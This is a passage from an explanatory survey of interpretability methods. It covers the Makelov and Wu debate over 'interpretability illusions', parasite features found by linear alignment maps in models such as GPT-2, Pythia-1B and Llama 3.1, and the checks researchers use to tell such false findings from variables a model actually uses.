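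Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, where the right answer is the name that the sentence doesn't repeat. Earlier work had found that some attention heads write the position of the repeated name to the residual stream, where later heads use it to choose the other name. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn one direction in that block's hidden units and another in the residual stream just after it. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

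| What they replaced | MLP hidden units | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect without its disconnected part, and replacing all the hidden units slightly strengthened the right answer. Disconnected directions are easy to find in the hidden layer because W₂ maps 3,072 hidden units to 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions don't affect the output. The residual direction passed both tests, although its disconnected part was only estimated from what three of the later heads read.

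Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that an intervention is not unfaithful just because it uses directions that the network ignores. There is no reason why a real variable should be encoded only in directions that later layers use. In the toy network, the third unit does carry x, but its direction (0, 0, 1) is the sum of a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and a second vector, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping with only the second vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction fails the test too.

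The output is 1.8 only because the second vector keeps its length of 0.45. Rescaling it to length 1, as a swap along a direction normally requires, brings the output back to 5. But the illusory direction then passes too, because the toy network's output depends on only one direction. Neither version of the test can therefore distinguish the two in this network.

Wu and colleagues also note that swapping along the MLP direction changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a null result. Makelov and colleagues think a shift of nearly half the model's preference is large for one component, since several components normally share the signal. Makelov and colleagues' second example, on factual recall, is weaker because they learned a separate direction for each pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Wu and colleagues reply that a direction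 trained on one pair will overfit, and that it tests only the trivial algorithm "return the source's answer".

The reply shows that a direction isn't necessarily spurious just because it has a disconnected part. Swapping the whole MLP vector gives better evidence, though this would also have no effect if the block contained two real signals that cancelled out. Makelov and colleagues consider such cancellation unlikely, partly because they found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random ones.

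Directions that the model ignores also make steering vectors ambiguous. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that adding such a direction to a steering vector produces a different vector with the same effect. Successful steering therefore can't show which of the two vectors the model uses.

### Parasite features

The false link between gender and number can arise without a disconnected or dormant direction. The network may use gender to choose pronouns, and it uses number to choose verbs. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) covers such cases with a broader definition. An alignment map finds a parasite feature if it combines a direction that separates the inputs with a causally independent direction that steers the output. The paper treats Makelov's illusion as a special case.

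They prove that an invertible linear map can create this link under three conditions:

- **Separation.** Along one direction, all inputs of one class lie above δ_disc and all inputs of the other lie below −δ_disc.
- **Steering.** Along another direction, moving an activation above δ_steer produces one behaviour and moving it below −δ_steer produces the other.
- **Enough room.** The two directions are not parallel, and

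gap / spread > (max + δ_steer) / 2δ_disc

Here gap is the smallest distance between any activation and a steering threshold, and max is the largest distance of any activation from zero along the steering direction. Spread is the largest difference between two inputs of the same class along the separating direction.

The inequality comes from bounding k, the distance a swap moves the activation along the steering direction per unit of difference it reads. Inputs from different classes differ by more than 2δ_disc, so if k is above the right-hand side, swapping between them always moves the activation past the threshold. Inputs from the same class differ by at most the spread, so if k is below the left-hand side, swapping between them never does. For example, suppose gender is always 0.8 to 1.2 from zero, number is always 0.9 to 1.1 from zero and δ_steer is 0.1. Then any k between 0.75 and 2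 works, including the 1.5 in the earlier example.

All of this holds even if the network doesn't connect the two directions. A similar theorem covers rotations, but it requires the classes to be further apart because a rotation can't amplify the difference it reads.

The definition's weak point is the term "causally independent", which Sutter, Yao and colleagues do not define formally. They suggest two signs of independence: the properties are unrelated in the training data, as gender and verb number are, or moving along one property's direction leaves the other's decision boundary unchanged.

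### Nonsense agreement and the carried digit

Sutter, Yao and colleagues tested the gender hypothesis on Pythia-1B, using phrases such as "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter". They rotated the whole activation, applied an invertible linear map to two of the new coordinates and then swapped one of them. This method is only slightly more flexible than the rotation in ordinary DAS, but it made the subject's gender control the verb's number on held-out sentences. Rotations alone had a weaker effect.

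Swaps between subjects of the same gender counted as successful if they changed nothing. This criterion is lenient, because a model that followed the hypothesis would already use plural verbs after feminine subjects.

Standard DAS, which uses rotations, can also produce this kind of false positive in a real language model. In GPT-2 Medium, rotations did about as well as the more flexible map, and at the best layer they multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 12 on average.

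Carrying the one in addition is a plausible algorithm, unlike the gender hypothesis. In "The sum of 27 and 64 is", the ones digits add up to more than 9, so the tens digit rises by one and the answer is 91. If an intervention replaces the carry with its value from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, the answer should become 81. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of such sums right, but attempts to locate a carry variable with rotations had failed in the MIB benchmark. Mueller and colleagues had already suggested that some of the models they tested might have no such variable.

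The slightly more flexible map did make the carry swap work on 1,000 held-out problems. Further checks suggested that this map had also found a parasite. Without those checks, a researcher could easily have concluded that the model had a carry variable there and that rotations were too limited to find it. The checks don't rule out a carry variable elsewhere in the model, perhaps in a nonlinear code.

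A linear search doesn't always find a false positive. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions to swap to search for the incoming carry in two versions of a model with different amounts of post-training. The swaps used about half the available dimensions but produced the intended answer on only 1.6% and 12.5% of held-out problems.

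### Mapping the outputs over the plane

To see how the carry swap worked, Sutter, Yao and colleagues moved activations to points across the plane they had found with the map. For each point, they chose a prompt at random and recorded how the model's answer changed. They did the same for the gender hypothesis and, for comparison, for subject-verb number agreement.

For ordinary agreement, singular and plural subjects lay in regions of the map with different outputs, so moving a singular subject to where plural subjects normally lie made the verb plural. In both parasitic cases, the two classes of input differed along one diagonal of the map, but the output changed along the other. All the original prompts lay in a region where the answer didn't change.

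The two-coordinate example has the same pattern. If we move "the man" from (−1, 1) to the position of "the woman" at (1, 1), the verb stays singular. It becomes plural only when the swap also changes the number. Replacing the whole plane instead of one coordinate would therefore reveal the problem, just as replacing all the MLP hidden units did in GPT-2.

The angle between the separating and steering directions is a quick summary of such a map. If they are perpendicular, the property that distinguishes the inputs isn't what changes the output. But the definition of a parasite doesn't require them to be perpendicular, and stretching the plane changes the angle between them. It is safer to check which output region each class of input falls in.

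### Removing the plane

If the model uses the plane to add, removing it should cause errors. Sutter, Yao and colleagues removed it by projecting the activations onto the directions perpendicular to it, and Llama's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random planes left accuracy at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points, so the discovered plane may matter slightly more than a random one. But about 45% of two-digit sums involve a carry, so losing a variable the model relied on should have caused far more errors.

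Even so, ablation can't prove that the model doesn't use the plane. Networks can compensate for a missing component, sometimes with backups that activate only when the usual component fails. The model might also store the carry in several places. A small drop in accuracy is therefore strong but incomplete evidence that the model doesn't use the plane. Ablation also can't test the gender hypothesis, because the model never makes verbs agree with gender.

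### Trying a hypothesis that should fail

In the most convincing check on the carry result, Sutter, Yao and colleagues kept the same inputs and layer but trained the map to change the answer by a number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. The swaps worked at least 96.6% of the time for every number, even though no sensible algorithm for addition uses a carry to change the answer by, say, 7. The success with 10 is therefore weak evidence that the model uses a carry variable.

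They found another false link in reviews such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding". The map made the topic, food or entertainment, control whether Llama called the sentiment positive or negative. On average, swapping the topic made the intended label 37 times more likely relative to the other. The test used nouns and adjectives absent from the training data, so testing on new words didn't expose the problem.

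Steering vectors need stronger controls than a random vector, too. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested vectors meant to make a model perform a particular word task against other vectors of the same length. In a Llama model, the intended vector had an effect of 0.82, and none of the four comparison vectors exceeded 0.09. In a Qwen model, the intended vector had an effect of 0.54, but three vectors that were not meant for the task had effects of 0.61 to 0.67. A random vector had an effect of only 0.18, so a researcher who used it as the only control would have thought the intended vector was specific to its task.

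The same study also changed which output labels stood for which answers. The models followed the new labels without steering, but the effect of steering did not reverse to match. The vectors may therefore have promoted particular output words instead of changing the task.

### Checking whether the edited activation is realistic

An edit can also succeed by pushing the network into a state it never normally reaches. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give an example with a small ReLU network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. Adding the difference of class means to a class B input changes the answer to A. For one of the two class B inputs, the answer changes only because the edit activates a hidden unit that is inactive on every real input. We therefore learn little from this case about how the network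 normally recognises class A.

Unusual activations are harmless if the edit changed only directions that don't affect the output of later layers. But an edit that looks harmless in one context may change the answer in another, so Grant and colleagues recommend testing each edit in several contexts and reporting how far the edited activations are from real ones.

This check can miss a parasite feature. If the writing direction in the gender example were (1, −1), the swap would turn "the man" into (1, −1), which is where we would expect "the women". The edited activation would look normal even though the swap had created a link between gender and number that the network doesn't use.
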